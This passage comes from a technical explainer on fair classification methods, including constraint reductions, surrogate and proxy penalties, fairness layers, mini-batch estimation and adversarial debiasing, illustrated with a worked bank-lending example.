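Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, kept the actual counts and changed the cost of each decision instead. Their algorithm repeatedly calls an ordinary learning program, which needs only to accept different costs for different mistakes. It starts from the Lagrangian, an expression that combines the error with the violation of the limit:

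error + λ × (gap − ε)

Here λ is a multiplier, and the algorithm changes it from round to round, whereas a penalty weight normally stays fixed throughout training.

For a given λ, the expression breaks down into a cost for each applicant. Approving one more person in group A raises the gap by 1/500, while one mistake raises the error by 1/1,000. The approval therefore adds a cost of 2λ mistakes, and an approval in group B saves the same amount. At λ = 0.12, the costs are:

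| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Label and weight for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 0.24 | 1 | Approve, 0.76 |
| A, defaulted | 1.24 | 0 | Reject, 1.24 |
| B, repaid | −0.24 | 1 | Approve, 1.24 |
| B, defaulted | 0.76 | 0 | Reject, 0.76 |

The learning program uses these labels and weights to minimise the weighted error. With access to the score and the group, it would approve people who score above 0.62 in group A and above 0.38 in group B. It can also use the same weights to train a group-blind model, which has to narrow the gap through other features.

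The cost adjustment for a group depends on the group's size. *Fair Regression* (2019), which applies the same idea to numerical predictions, derives the adjustment as the group's multiplier divided by its share of the data, minus the sum of all the multipliers. In the example, the multipliers are 0.12 for A and −0.12 for B, which reproduces the adjustments of 0.24 and −0.24. If a group made up a tenth of the applicants and had a multiplier of 0.12, and the multipliers still summed to zero, its adjustment would be 1.2, which is more than the cost of one mistake.

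After each round, the algorithm measures the gap and updates λ. A simple rule adds a fixed multiple of the violation and never lets λ fall below zero. With a 10-point limit and a step size of 0.4, the rule is:

new λ = max(0, λ + 0.4 × (gap − 0.10))

The table follows the bank through four rounds. A positive gap favours group A.

| Round | λ | Thresholds in A and B | Gap | Accuracy | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
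| 1 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 20 points | 72% | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.54 and 0.46 | 20 points | 72% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.58 and 0.42 | 20 points | 72% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.62 and 0.38 | −20 points | 68% | 0 |

While the gap exceeds the limit, the multiplier rises and overshoots. It then falls back to zero, and the cycle repeats. (A second multiplier limits gaps in favour of group B, but in this run it is too small to change any decision.) None of the four classifiers satisfies the limit on its own, but their average does, with a mean gap of 10 points and a mean accuracy of 71%, the same as group thresholds achieved.

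Agarwal and colleagues' method therefore returns a randomised classifier, which draws one of the trained models for each applicant. The limit holds on average over these draws. If the bank drew one model each morning and used it all day, the gap would be 20 points every day, in one direction or the other. Two identical applicants can also receive different decisions, which a bank may find hard to defend.

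Their own update rule is exponential. For each limit k, it keeps a running total θₖ of the step size multiplied by the violation, and then sets

λₖ = B × exp(θₖ) / (1 + Σ exp(θⱼ))

where B caps the sum of the multipliers and j runs over all the limits. Suppose B is 1, the step size is 2, and the bank limits the gap to 10 points in each direction. Both multipliers start at 0.33 and cancel out. In the first round, the 20-point gap exceeds the limit on A's advantage by 0.10 and is 0.30 below the limit on B's advantage. The totals become 0.2 and −0.6, and the multipliers 0.44 and 0.20. The algorithm stops when neither a new classifier nor new multipliers could improve on the averages so far by more than a chosen tolerance.

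The method covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, but not predictive parity, because the classifier determines which applicants count towards precision. To include predictive parity, Jiang and Dobriban fix a target precision, which makes the constraint linear in each group's true and false positive rates, and repeat the calculation for other targets. On COMPAS and a census income dataset, they approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity at the same time while changing few of the original decisions.

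The reduction by Agarwal and colleagues limits the gap between each group's approval rate and the overall rate, not the gap between the two groups. A bound of 5 points would allow the bank to approve 55% of A and 45% of B, a gap of 10 points. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), which documents fairness methods in a standard format, also warns that in the AIF360 software library's implementation, the difference between two groups can reach twice the bound.

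### Several limits at once

*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extended the reduction to outcomes with more than two classes and to limits on both demographic parity and equalised odds at once. Each limit has its own multiplier, and each training example receives a weight for every possible class. In the paper's analysis, the bound on the distance from the best solution is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

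The experiments used logistic regression on seven multi-class datasets and three binary ones, with ten-fold cross-validation. On the multi-class data, at least one version of the method beat plain logistic regression on the balance of fairness and predictive quality in 90.5% of comparisons. Predictive quality was mostly maintained, but fell somewhat on the two datasets with the most classes. One of the seven multi-class datasets contains wine grades, with wine type as the protected attribute, so it tests the optimiser more than fairness to people.

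The binary results were more mixed. The original algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues generally did best on the criterion it was set to enforce, but when that criterion was demographic parity, it worsened the error-rate gaps on Adult, a dataset of US census records used to predict high incomes. The combined version narrowed every gap on all three datasets, though usually by less than the original algorithm did when set to enforce the matching criterion. The combined version is therefore more useful to a bank that faces several requirements than to one that has settled on a single criterion.

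### Multipliers in gradient training

Retraining a neural network from scratch in every round would be slow, so developers commonly alternate between a gradient step on the model and a step on the multiplier. The gradient step uses the slope of the gap, so they replace the count of approvals, which changes in jumps, with a surrogate, a smooth function that approximates it.

Cotter and colleagues identify two problems with this approach. In non-convex problems, the model and the multiplier may never settle and can oscillate between solutions, much as the bank's thresholds did. The surrogate can also mismeasure the violation. Suppose the limit is 15 points and the surrogate for each approval rate is the average score. If the average scores differ by 12 points but the approval rates differ by 20, the limit appears to hold and the multiplier stays at zero.

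Their solution, the proxy-Lagrangian, uses the surrogate only to update the model, which requires a gradient, and uses the real count to update the multiplier. In the example, the violation is 5 percentage points, so a step size of 0.4 raises the multiplier by 0.02. The multiplier keeps rising until the decisions themselves meet the limit or the model can do no better.

The two steps now optimize different quantities, so the usual convergence argument no longer applies. Cotter and colleagues prove that a suitable version of the procedure still yields a mixture of models that is nearly optimal and nearly satisfies the limits. They can reduce this mixture to at most one more model than there are constraints. Limiting the gap in both directions counts as two constraints, so three models are enough. The proof assumes a solver that can handle the non-convex training problem, but in practice they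 use stochastic gradient descent. They also offer a version that returns a single model, without the guarantee.

### Proxies that hide a gap

*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) showed for several popular methods that a model can satisfy a proxy perfectly and still have a large gap. With the covariance proxy, one cause is the intercept, the constant that a linear model adds to every applicant's distance. Changing it moves both groups' averages equally, so the covariance stays the same while the decisions change. For the bank's scores, the covariance is 0.03 at every threshold, but the gap is 20 points at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and zero at 0.1, where the bank approves everyone. The result at 0.1 contradicts a remark by Zafar and colleagues that equal approval rates imply a covariance near zero in large samples.

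A flexible model can also change the distances without changing any decisions. Suppose training moves the 100 lowest-scoring applicants in group A from a distance of −0.3 to −0.9. Group A's average falls by 0.12 to match group B's, so the covariance becomes zero. The bank rejects these 100 people either way, so it still approves 60% of A and 40% of B.

Lohaus and colleagues observed this kind of failure on 1,000 training examples from the Adult dataset. When the model was complex, tightening the covariance limit had almost no effect on the true gap. Regularisation, the setting that keeps a model simple, affected the gap more than the covariance limit did.

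Other relaxations had different faults. Wu and colleagues (2019) constrained the gap using a convex upper bound and a concave lower bound. On a small artificial dataset, no classifier could satisfy both bounds for any permitted gap up to 1.13, although a real gap cannot exceed 1. Donini and colleagues (2018) gave a condition under which a linear proxy stays close to the true gap, but a developer can check this condition only after training, when measuring the gap itself is just as easy.

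Lohaus and colleagues proposed SearchFair, which adds a weighted convex approximation of the gap to the loss and searches for the right weight. The model favours different groups at the two ends of the weight range, so if the true gap changes continuously across the range, it must pass through zero. The search measures the gap at the midpoint, keeps the half of the range that contains the crossing, and repeats. It is guaranteed to work only if the training problem is strongly convex and few applicants are exactly on the decision boundary. The lending example doesn't meet the second condition, because 100 applicants have the same score and cross the boundary together.

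In tests on six datasets with a target gap of zero, SearchFair consistently came close to zero, and only the method of Cotter and colleagues did as well. The covariance proxy did reasonably well with simple models on some datasets but usually did worse with complex models. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, only SearchFair and the method of Cotter and colleagues achieved small gaps, with a slight loss of accuracy. On Adult, every method that closed the demographic parity gap gave nearly everyone the same label.

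The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the older methods, because Lohaus and colleagues chose those methods' other settings for accuracy alone. When they chose the settings for fairness as well, the older methods' gaps shrank, but they object that it is then unclear whether the limit or the tuning reduced the gaps. A bank that only wants a small gap may not care which did, provided that it measures the gap directly.

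### Steeper surrogates

If a loose surrogate causes the problem, a closer one should help. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) uses S-shaped functions that rise from 0 to 1 around the threshold, and imposes hard limits on them.

The curve's steepness strongly affects how closely the surrogate gap matches the true gap. An ordinary sigmoid, which is an S-shaped curve, gives 0.52 to an applicant whose score is 0.1 above the threshold. On the bank's scores, it produces a surrogate gap of 3 points when the true gap is 20. If the bank first multiplies each score's distance from the threshold by 50, the same applicant receives 0.99 and the surrogate gap is 20 points.

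This closeness gives a guarantee that the covariance lacks. If every surrogate value lies within γ of 0 or 1, the true gap on the same data can exceed the surrogate gap by only about γ when both are small. With a surrogate limit of 5 points and γ = 0.02, the true gap is at most about 7 points. However, the closeness also makes the problem non-convex, with steep slopes near the threshold and almost none elsewhere. Khatti and colleagues still found that their solver worked well with larger multipliers.

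The method was tested with a small neural network on Adult and a linear model on Law School, a dataset of US law students. The limits set a minimum ratio between the groups' positive-decision rates, as the four-fifths rule does. Models trained with unscaled sigmoids missed the requested ratios by a wide margin. When the distances were multiplied by 50, the achieved ratios closely matched the requested ones.

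At a minimum ratio of 0.8, accuracy on the training data was 90.1% on Law School and 81.4% on Adult. Adding a second limit, which Khatti and colleagues call equal impact, barely changed accuracy on Law School but lowered it to 75.7% on Adult. In the version of Adult that Boubekraoui and colleagues used, 75.7% of people have low incomes, so a model could be about as accurate by predicting a low income for everyone. The optimiser met both limits, but the resulting Adult classifier may have been of little use.

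### A layer that enforces the limit

*Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) builds the limit into the network. Its fairness layer takes the network's outputs for a batch of people and replaces them with the closest set that satisfies the limit, usually the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. The bank's average scores are 0.56 in group A and 0.44 in group B. If the limit on the difference were 0.05, the layer would lower every score in A by 0.035 and raise every score in B by the same amount.

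The layer also operates during training. When the outputs reach the limit, it removes the part of the gradient that would change the difference between the averages and passes on the rest. The network therefore learns with the correction in place, whereas ordinary post-processing corrects a network only after training.

However, the guarantee covers average outputs, not decisions. After the adjustment, the scores are 0.765, 0.565, 0.365 and 0.165 in group A and 0.835, 0.635, 0.435 and 0.235 in group B. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank still approves 60% of A and 40% of B. Troxell and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on decisions would make the layer's problem non-convex and non-differentiable, and they use averages as a proxy. For yes-or-no decisions, the method therefore shares a weakness with the covariance. It is better suited to cases where the output is itself the result, such as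 a predicted wage or an interest rate.

The layer also needs each person's group when it makes predictions, and one applicant's score can depend on who else is in the batch. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues carry a multiplier from one batch to the next. Individual batches may then exceed the limit, but the average gap, weighted by batch size, approaches the permitted level as the number of batches grows.

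The main comparison is with projection, which applies the same correction only after training. On 2,102 US small-business loans, with limits for rural and newly created businesses, the layer improved a standard measure of ranking quality by 1.46% on average over 25 random splits of the data. On two large sets of face images, it was more accurate than projection with all five network designs. For example, one design detected smiles with 91.8% accuracy using the layer and 88.8% using projection. On 32 artificial datasets, the layer had the lowest test loss in 22 to 27 cases, depending on batch size, but did worse on several that confined the outputs to a narrow range.

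Penalty methods did far worse on the images, with about 50% accuracy at detecting smiles. The penalty weights were so large that the prediction task had almost no effect on training, so this result is little evidence of how a well-chosen penalty would perform. The smaller gains over projection are more informative.

### Limits on new data

Even a limit on actual decisions holds only for the data on which the bank measures it. Suppose a rule would approve exactly half of each group in the long run. In a new batch of 500 applicants per group, the gap in approval rates has a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points and exceeds 5 points by chance in about 11% of batches. With 50 applicants per group, it exceeds 5 points in about 60% of batches.

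A tighter limit usually lowers accuracy, so training tends to produce a rule right at the limit, which adds to the risk of breaking it on new data. A rule with a long-run gap of 10 points would break a 10-point limit in about half of all new batches. To stay within the limit in 95% of batches with 500 people per group, the bank would need a rule with a long-run gap of about 5 points. Agarwal and colleagues include an allowance for sampling error, but it loosens the limit on the training data so that an unlucky sample does not exclude a good classifier, and does not provide the margin needed for new batches.

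Training also searches through many models and may select one whose gap is small partly by luck. This is more likely with flexible models and small groups. Jiang and Dobriban warn that noisy estimates from a small sample can make a set of limits impossible to satisfy. When Troxell and colleagues tuned penalties on the small-business loans, violation sizes often differed widely between the validation and test data. Khatti and colleagues, with more than 16,000 training examples in each dataset, report similar results on training and test data.

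The applicants can also change. Suppose that next year 50 people in group B score 0.4 instead of 0.2. The same rule that gave exact parity would then approve 55% of group B and 50% of group A. More training data from the earlier year would not have prevented this gap.

Demographic parity doesn't depend on repayment, so the bank can measure it on this month's applicants and adjust the rule immediately. Cotter and colleagues add that training with such limits can use large amounts of unlabelled data.

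## Penalties on a classifier's scores

Instead of imposing a limit, a developer can add a penalty to the training loss. With λ again as the penalty weight, the general form is:

prediction loss + λ × dependence on the protected attribute

The prediction loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. The penalty is zero when the model's output has no measured relationship with the group, and grows as the relationship gets stronger.

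This form is popular partly because it is easy to use. *FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2024) provides a library of penalties that a developer can add to the loss of an existing neural network. The extra computation doesn't grow with the network's complexity, because the penalty and the original loss share the gradient calculation through the network.

The demographic parity gap has no usable gradient for training, so developers penalise some property of the scores instead. The main penalties differ in which property they measure.

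### The gap between mean scores

The simplest penalty is the difference between the groups' average scores:

|mean score in A − mean score in B|

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) applies it to models that separate an object from its background, using the average predicted probability that a pixel belongs to the object.

For the bank, the penalty is 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12, but the approval rates differ by 0.20. The two figures would agree if the bank approved applicants at random, each with a probability equal to their score, so that a score of 0.6 gave a 60% chance of a loan. Buyl and colleagues define their penalties for such random decisions, but warn that real decision-makers may apply a fixed threshold instead.

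The mean gap is also the average approval gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with gaps in favour of group B counted as negative, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.55, while half of the other group scores 0.9 and half scores 0.2. Both groups average 0.55, so the penalty is zero whatever the value of λ. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the classifier approves 100% of the first group and 50% of the second. The first group is 50 percentage points ahead at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.55, and the second is 50 points ahead between 0.55 and 0.9. The gaps cancel because these ranges are equally wide.

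*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes equal mean scores as necessary but not sufficient for demographic parity. That is right if parity means equal approval rates at every threshold. Equal mean scores are not necessary for parity at a single threshold, since a threshold of 0.1 closes the bank's approval gap without changing any score.

A model can also reduce the mean gap without treating the groups any more equally. If it halves every score, the gap falls from 0.12 to 0.06, but group A's average is still 27% higher than group B's. Buyl and colleagues prevent this by dividing each group's average by the overall average before comparing them. They also found that penalties of this type push all the scores in a group up or down by the same amount, and so provide little information about which individual scores to change. Their alternative penalises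 the distance between the model's scores and the closest set of scores that satisfies the criterion, which pushes some scores harder than others.

### Mutual information

The Prejudice Remover, the 2012 method that surveys classify in different ways, penalises the mutual information between the prediction and the protected attribute:

I = Σ P(group, decision) × log [P(group, decision) / (P(group) × P(decision))]

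The sum runs over every combination of group and decision. If decisions are independent of group, every ratio is 1 and the total is zero. Under the bank's threshold rule, approved members of group A make up 0.30 of all applicants; they would make up 0.25 if decisions were independent of group. With natural logarithms, the terms for the four combinations add up to 0.020.

The formula works for any number of groups and outcomes. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues use it for eight subgroups of the Adult census data, defined by combinations of sex, race and relationship status, and for a task with three outcome classes.

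To obtain gradients, Monnier and colleagues replace the count of decisions with the sum of the model's probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, the scores then affect the result only through each group's average. The penalty for the bank falls to 0.0072, and in the example with equal means it is zero. Mutual information between the group and the score itself would be at its maximum in that example, because each person's score identifies their group. The penalty fails to detect this dependence because of how the method estimates mutual information, not because of mutual information itself.

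Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, use a close relative based on the chi-squared statistic:

Σ P(group, decision)² / (P(group) × P(decision)) − 1

Computed from the model's probabilities instead of its decisions, this equals 0.0144 for the bank, the square of the 0.12 mean gap. Mutual information is about half that. Both penalties therefore fall to roughly a quarter when the gap halves, so they push less strongly to close a gap as it shrinks.

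A model can therefore have very low mutual information and still have a noticeable gap. In one test on Adult with 20 subgroups, Monnier and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that penalises differences in positive-decision rates. At the strongest setting, their model had lower mutual information, 0.0045 against 0.0054. But the distances between each subgroup's rate and the overall rate added up to 0.191 for their model and 0.081 for the earlier method. Their model was much more accurate, at 78.8% against 60.2%.

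### Wasserstein distance

To stop gaps from cancelling, a penalty can ignore their direction. The Wasserstein distance between two sets of scores is the average size of the approval gap over all thresholds:

W = ∫ |approval rate in A at t − approval rate in B at t| dt, for t from 0 to 1

This distance is also the smallest average amount by which one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. For the bank it is 0.12, the same as the mean gap, because at every threshold the share of group A scoring above it is at least as large as the other group's. In the example with equal means it is 0.35, since half of the second group would have to move down from 0.9 to 0.55 and the other half up from 0.2 to 0.55. The distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

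The Wasserstein distance between two groups' scores can be small even when the decisions based on those scores differ greatly between the groups. If everyone in group A scored 0.51 and everyone in group B scored 0.49, the distance would be 0.02, but a threshold of 0.5 would approve all of A and none of B.

*Metrizing Fairness* interprets the Wasserstein distance in a way that explains this. Suppose a function describes how much a person benefits from each possible score. The Wasserstein distance is the largest difference in average benefit between the groups, over all functions in which the benefit never changes by more than the score does. This suits an interest rate that changes gradually with the score, but not a loan decision, where the whole benefit arrives at the threshold. The corresponding measure for loan decisions is the Kolmogorov distance, the largest gap in approval rates at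 any threshold, which would be 1 in this case. *Metrizing Fairness* recommends other distances because they are easier to optimise.

### Kernel measures

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares people in pairs. It uses a kernel, a function that rates how similar two scores are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(s, s′) = exp(−(s − s′)² / (2σ²))

Identical scores have a similarity of 1, and the value falls towards 0 as scores move apart. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. The measure is then:

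MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k across the groups

If the groups have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only in that case.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether people with similar scores tend to belong to the same group. For N people, a common estimate is:

HSIC = (1/N²) × tr(KHLH)

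The table K holds the similarity between the scores of each pair of examples, and L holds the similarity between their groups, such as 1 for the same group and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the result. HSIC can also handle a continuous attribute such as age.

With two groups and this choice of L, HSIC equals MMD² multiplied by 2 × (share of A × share of B)². Both therefore detect the same differences, but HSIC gives them less weight when one group is small. The multiplier is 0.125 for groups of equal size and 0.016 if one group is a tenth of the population, so the penalty for the same difference in scores is about an eighth as large in the second case.

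Both depend heavily on the bandwidth. In the example with equal means, MMD² is 1.07 at σ = 0.2 but only about 0.000001 at σ = 10. At the wider bandwidth, all scores between 0 and 1 count as nearly identical, so the measure would detect little except a difference in means. The guarantee that it is zero only for identical distributions is then of little use, because λ would have to be enormous for the difference to matter.

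### The Cauchy-Schwarz regulariser

In December 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed a penalty built from the same three averages:

CS = log(average k within A) + log(average k within B) − 2 × log(average k across the groups)

A kernel represents each group's scores as a vector. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between the two vectors, while the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence depends only on the angle between them, so it ignores differences in their lengths.

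The following table gives every measure for three cases, with equally large groups and σ = 0.2 for the kernels.

| Measure | The bank's applicants | All 0.55, against half 0.9 and half 0.2 | All 0.51, against all 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gap at 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Mean gap | 0.12 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Mutual information, from mean scores | 0.0072 | 0 | 0.0002 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
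| MMD² | 0.079 | 1.07 | 0.010 |
| HSIC | 0.010 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 0.16 | 2.37 | 0.010 |

The last column has the largest approval gap, but every penalty is far smaller there than for the bank. Because the penalties have different scales, a value of λ can only be interpreted together with its penalty. Liu and colleagues tried weights from 0.5 to 4 for the mean gap and from 0.1 to 1,000 for HSIC.

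Their theoretical argument is that, when both distributions are bell curves, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is never larger than the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another common measure of how far two distributions differ. They call this a tighter bound and expect it to carry over better to new data. The argument is weak because, for bell curves with the same spread, the two divergences differ at most by a constant factor, which a change in λ would cancel. The inequality also means that a small KL divergence guarantees a small Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, but not the reverse. Lowy and colleagues make the more useful argument that their chi-squared penalty is an upper bound on mutual information and several other measures, so reducing it keeps those small too.

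The experimental results are better support. Liu and colleagues trained neural networks on ten random splits of each dataset. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, the averages were:

| Penalty | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 16.5 points | 8.4 points |
| Mean gap | 82.4% | 1.3 points | 20.2 points |
| Prejudice Remover | 81.8% | 0.7 points | 12.5 points |
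| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 points | 18.5 points |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 points | 2.3 points |

The Prejudice Remover and mean gap penalties came closer to demographic parity but widened the gap in true positive rates compared with no penalty. Only the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty reduced both gaps. Over four tabular datasets, each tested for sex and for race, it had the smallest true positive rate gap in seven of eight comparisons and the smallest demographic parity gap in four. It is not obvious why a penalty on overall score distributions should do best on true positive rates. On CelebA face photographs, all the penalties cut accuracy, from 78% to between 62% and 67%.

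The method's sensitivity to its settings is a concern. Raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.05 on Adult cut the demographic parity gap from 6.7 to 2.8 points, but raising it to 0.1 widened the gap. Bandwidth mattered more. At σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the gap was 3 to 4 points but accuracy fell to 24.8%. That is about the share of high earners in the data, so the model was probably predicting a high income for nearly everyone. At σ = 10, which Liu and colleagues recommend, accuracy was 85.5% but the gap was 20.3 points, larger than with no penalty. None of the seven bandwidths in this test gave both a small gap and good accuracy, although Liu and colleagues conclude that the method is not overly sensitive to bandwidth. In a separate test of the same kernel at σ = 1, accuracy was 84.7% and the gap was 5.6 points. These results are hard to reconcile, and the main figures need independent replication.

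### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

All these penalties target demographic parity, because they compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other. For equal opportunity, the same formula applies only to people with a positive label. The mean-gap version is:

|mean score of repayers in A − mean score of repayers in B|

For the bank, these averages are 0.657 and 0.564, so the penalty is 0.094, while the true positive rates differ by 14.9 percentage points. For equalised odds, the developer adds the corresponding term for people who default. That term is also 0.094, which brings the total to 0.187.

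Monnier and colleagues do the same with mutual information and give each label its own weight. On Adult, they needed a penalty weight of about 0.16 to bring all differences in positive-decision rates between subgroups within 20 percentage points. For true positive rates, they needed a weight of about 12.6, roughly 80 times as large.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* also tests a penalty that sums the demographic parity and equalised odds terms. The two criteria also conflict when applied to average scores, so at the bank a large enough λ would push the model towards scores that carry little information about repayment.

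Predictive parity is harder to enforce with a penalty. Buyl and colleagues tested several penalties for it on four datasets, and none worked well. Their distance-based penalty, which had worked best for demographic parity and equal opportunity, usually worsened both predictive parity and the model's ability to rank people correctly.

### Estimates from mini-batches

Neural networks usually train on mini-batches, small random samples of the data, and take one gradient step after each. The prediction loss in a batch is right on average. The penalty isn't, because chance differences between the groups in a batch look like dependence. For a squared mean gap, the expected value in a batch is:

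true gap² + variance of scores in A / number from A + variance of scores in B / number from B

The bank's scores have a variance of 0.054 in each group. In a batch with 16 people from each group, the expected penalty is 0.021 instead of the true 0.014. In a batch with 30 people from A and two from B, the expected penalty is 0.043, and two-thirds of that is noise. Training can reduce the noise by narrowing the spread of scores within each group, which makes the scores less informative without closing the gap between the groups.

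Small groups also make the direction of the penalty unreliable. With 16 people from each group, group B has the higher average in about 7% of batches, and the penalty then pushes the scores the wrong way. With 30 people from one group and two from the other, this happens in about 24% of batches.

*Metrizing Fairness* proves that a batch overstates the penalty on average for a family of distances that includes Wasserstein and MMD. Buyl and colleagues measured this effect by calculating one of their penalties for an unfair income model at different batch sizes. Small batches gave much too high a value, and some contained nobody from one of the groups. At about 1,024 people per batch, the average was close to the value for all 39,133 people in the test data. They used batches of 4,096 to be safe.

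Larger batches are the simplest remedy, but they use more memory, and the computation for kernel penalties grows with the square of the batch size. A batch of 1,024 involves about a million pairs. *Metrizing Fairness* instead corrects the estimate, both for MMD² and for a squared distance between the approval curves. Its way of drawing batches would distort the prediction loss, so it corrects the loss as well.

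Lowy and colleagues rewrite the penalty so that each person contributes a separate term. For example, a squared gap g² is the maximum of 2wg − w² over w, reached at w = g. If w is fixed and the group sizes in the full dataset are known, this expression is an average over individuals, so even one randomly chosen person gives an unbiased estimate of it. The algorithm alternates between improving the model and updating w, which carries information about the gap from one batch to the next. They prove that the algorithm converges for any batch size to a point where the gradient is nearly zero, though this point may not be the best solution.

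They tested it with logistic regression on Adult. With one person per batch, the rival methods did no better than randomly replacing predictions with the majority label, while their method nearly matched its full-data results with four people per batch. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) reports a similar pattern on a version of Adult with an under-represented minority group, where most other methods did worse at batch sizes of two and eight.

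Small batches are sometimes less harmful. *FairGrad* (2022), which adjusts the weights of training examples using the fairness measured in each batch, produced consistently fair models at every batch size it tried on CelebA. It still recommends larger batches because their results varied slightly less.

Equal opportunity makes the shortage worse because it counts only people with positive labels. A random batch of 32 bank applicants would include about nine repayers from group A and seven from group B. On Adult, where about a quarter of people have the positive label, Monnier and colleagues had weaker results for equal opportunity than for demographic parity, particularly for non-white subgroups.

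## Penalties that use a second classifier

The penalties above measure dependence with a fixed formula, and each formula misses some differences between groups. Adversarial training, or adversarial debiasing, replaces the formula with a second classifier, called the adversary. The adversary learns to predict each person's group from the output of the main classifier, called the predictor. The more accurate the adversary is, the larger the predictor's penalty.

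### One round of training

Each round of training has four steps:

1. The predictor calculates scores for a batch of applicants.
2. The adversary receives the scores and estimates the probability that each applicant belongs to group A.
3. The training program adjusts the adversary to lower the adversary's loss.
4. The program adjusts the predictor to lower the prediction loss and raise the adversary's loss.

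The predictor's objective is therefore:

prediction loss − λ × adversary's loss

The adversary's loss is usually cross-entropy. With two groups of equal size and no input, the adversary's best estimate is 1/2 for everyone, which gives a loss of 0.693. If its input is the bank's decisions at a threshold of 0.5, its best estimates are 0.6 for approved applicants and 0.4 for rejected ones, and its loss falls to 0.673. The reduction of 0.020 is the mutual information between group and decision. If its input is the scores instead, the loss can fall to 0.659. The reduction achieved by an ideal adversary is therefore the full mutual information between group and score, which the formula based on average scores could not measure.

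The program can alternate between steps 3 and 4, or it can combine them with a gradient reversal layer between the predictor and the adversary. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) describes this layer, which passes values forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients that come back from the adversary by −λ. Minimising the two losses together then moves the adversary's weights to lower the adversary's loss and the predictor's weights to raise it. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) applies the technique to a language model.

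### The projection term

A combined step can still help the adversary. Suppose the predictor has two weights. Raising the first increases both the prediction loss and the adversary's loss at a rate of 1. Raising the second increases the prediction loss at a rate of 2 and leaves the adversary's loss unchanged. With λ = 0.5, the combined gradient for the first weight is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so training lowers that weight, and the adversary's loss falls.

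To prevent this, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, subtract one more term:

update = prediction gradient − projection − λ × adversary's gradient

The projection is the part of the prediction gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. In the example, subtracting it removes the 1 from the first weight's gradient and leaves −0.5, so training raises that weight and the adversary's loss increases. The second weight still falls, which lowers the prediction loss overall.

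The projection also changes what λ does. In an ordinary penalty, a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh some extra dependence. The projection leaves only the part of the prediction gradient that is perpendicular to the adversary's gradient, so the two can't cancel. For any positive λ, training can settle only where the adversary's gradient is zero. This makes the method closer to a strict parity constraint than its penalty-like formula suggests.

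*Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification* (Celis and Keswani, 2019) compared the two updates on Adult and on synthetic datasets with different degrees of correlation between the label and the group. The update with the projection always brought the groups' positive-decision rates closer together.

### What the adversary must see

For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the predictor's output. For equal opportunity, it trains only on people with a positive label. For equalised odds, it receives both the output and the true label.

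The label alone helps the adversary guess a person's group. In the bank example, guessing A for everyone who would repay and B for everyone who would default is right 56% of the time. Adding the bank's decisions raises the best accuracy to 60%. If the decisions satisfied equalised odds, the best accuracy would stay at 56%. Training the predictor can't change how well the label predicts the group, so it affects only the accuracy that the predictor's output adds.

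Zhang and colleagues tested this version on the Adult dataset with logistic regression. The table gives their results for women and men, with the positive-decision rates calculated from their counts.

| Rate | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| Positive decisions | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

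Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences in error rates were not statistically significant. The true positive rate gap narrowed almost entirely because the rate for men fell. A demographic parity gap of 10 points remained, because far more men than women in the data have high incomes.

### How guessing the group relates to the parity gap

For yes-or-no decisions, the adversary's success translates directly into the demographic parity gap. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the members of A whom the adversary guesses correctly, and the members of B whom it guesses correctly. If group A has the higher approval rate, the best strategy is to guess A for everyone approved and B for everyone rejected:

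balanced accuracy = ½ × [P(D = 1 | A) + P(D = 0 | B)]

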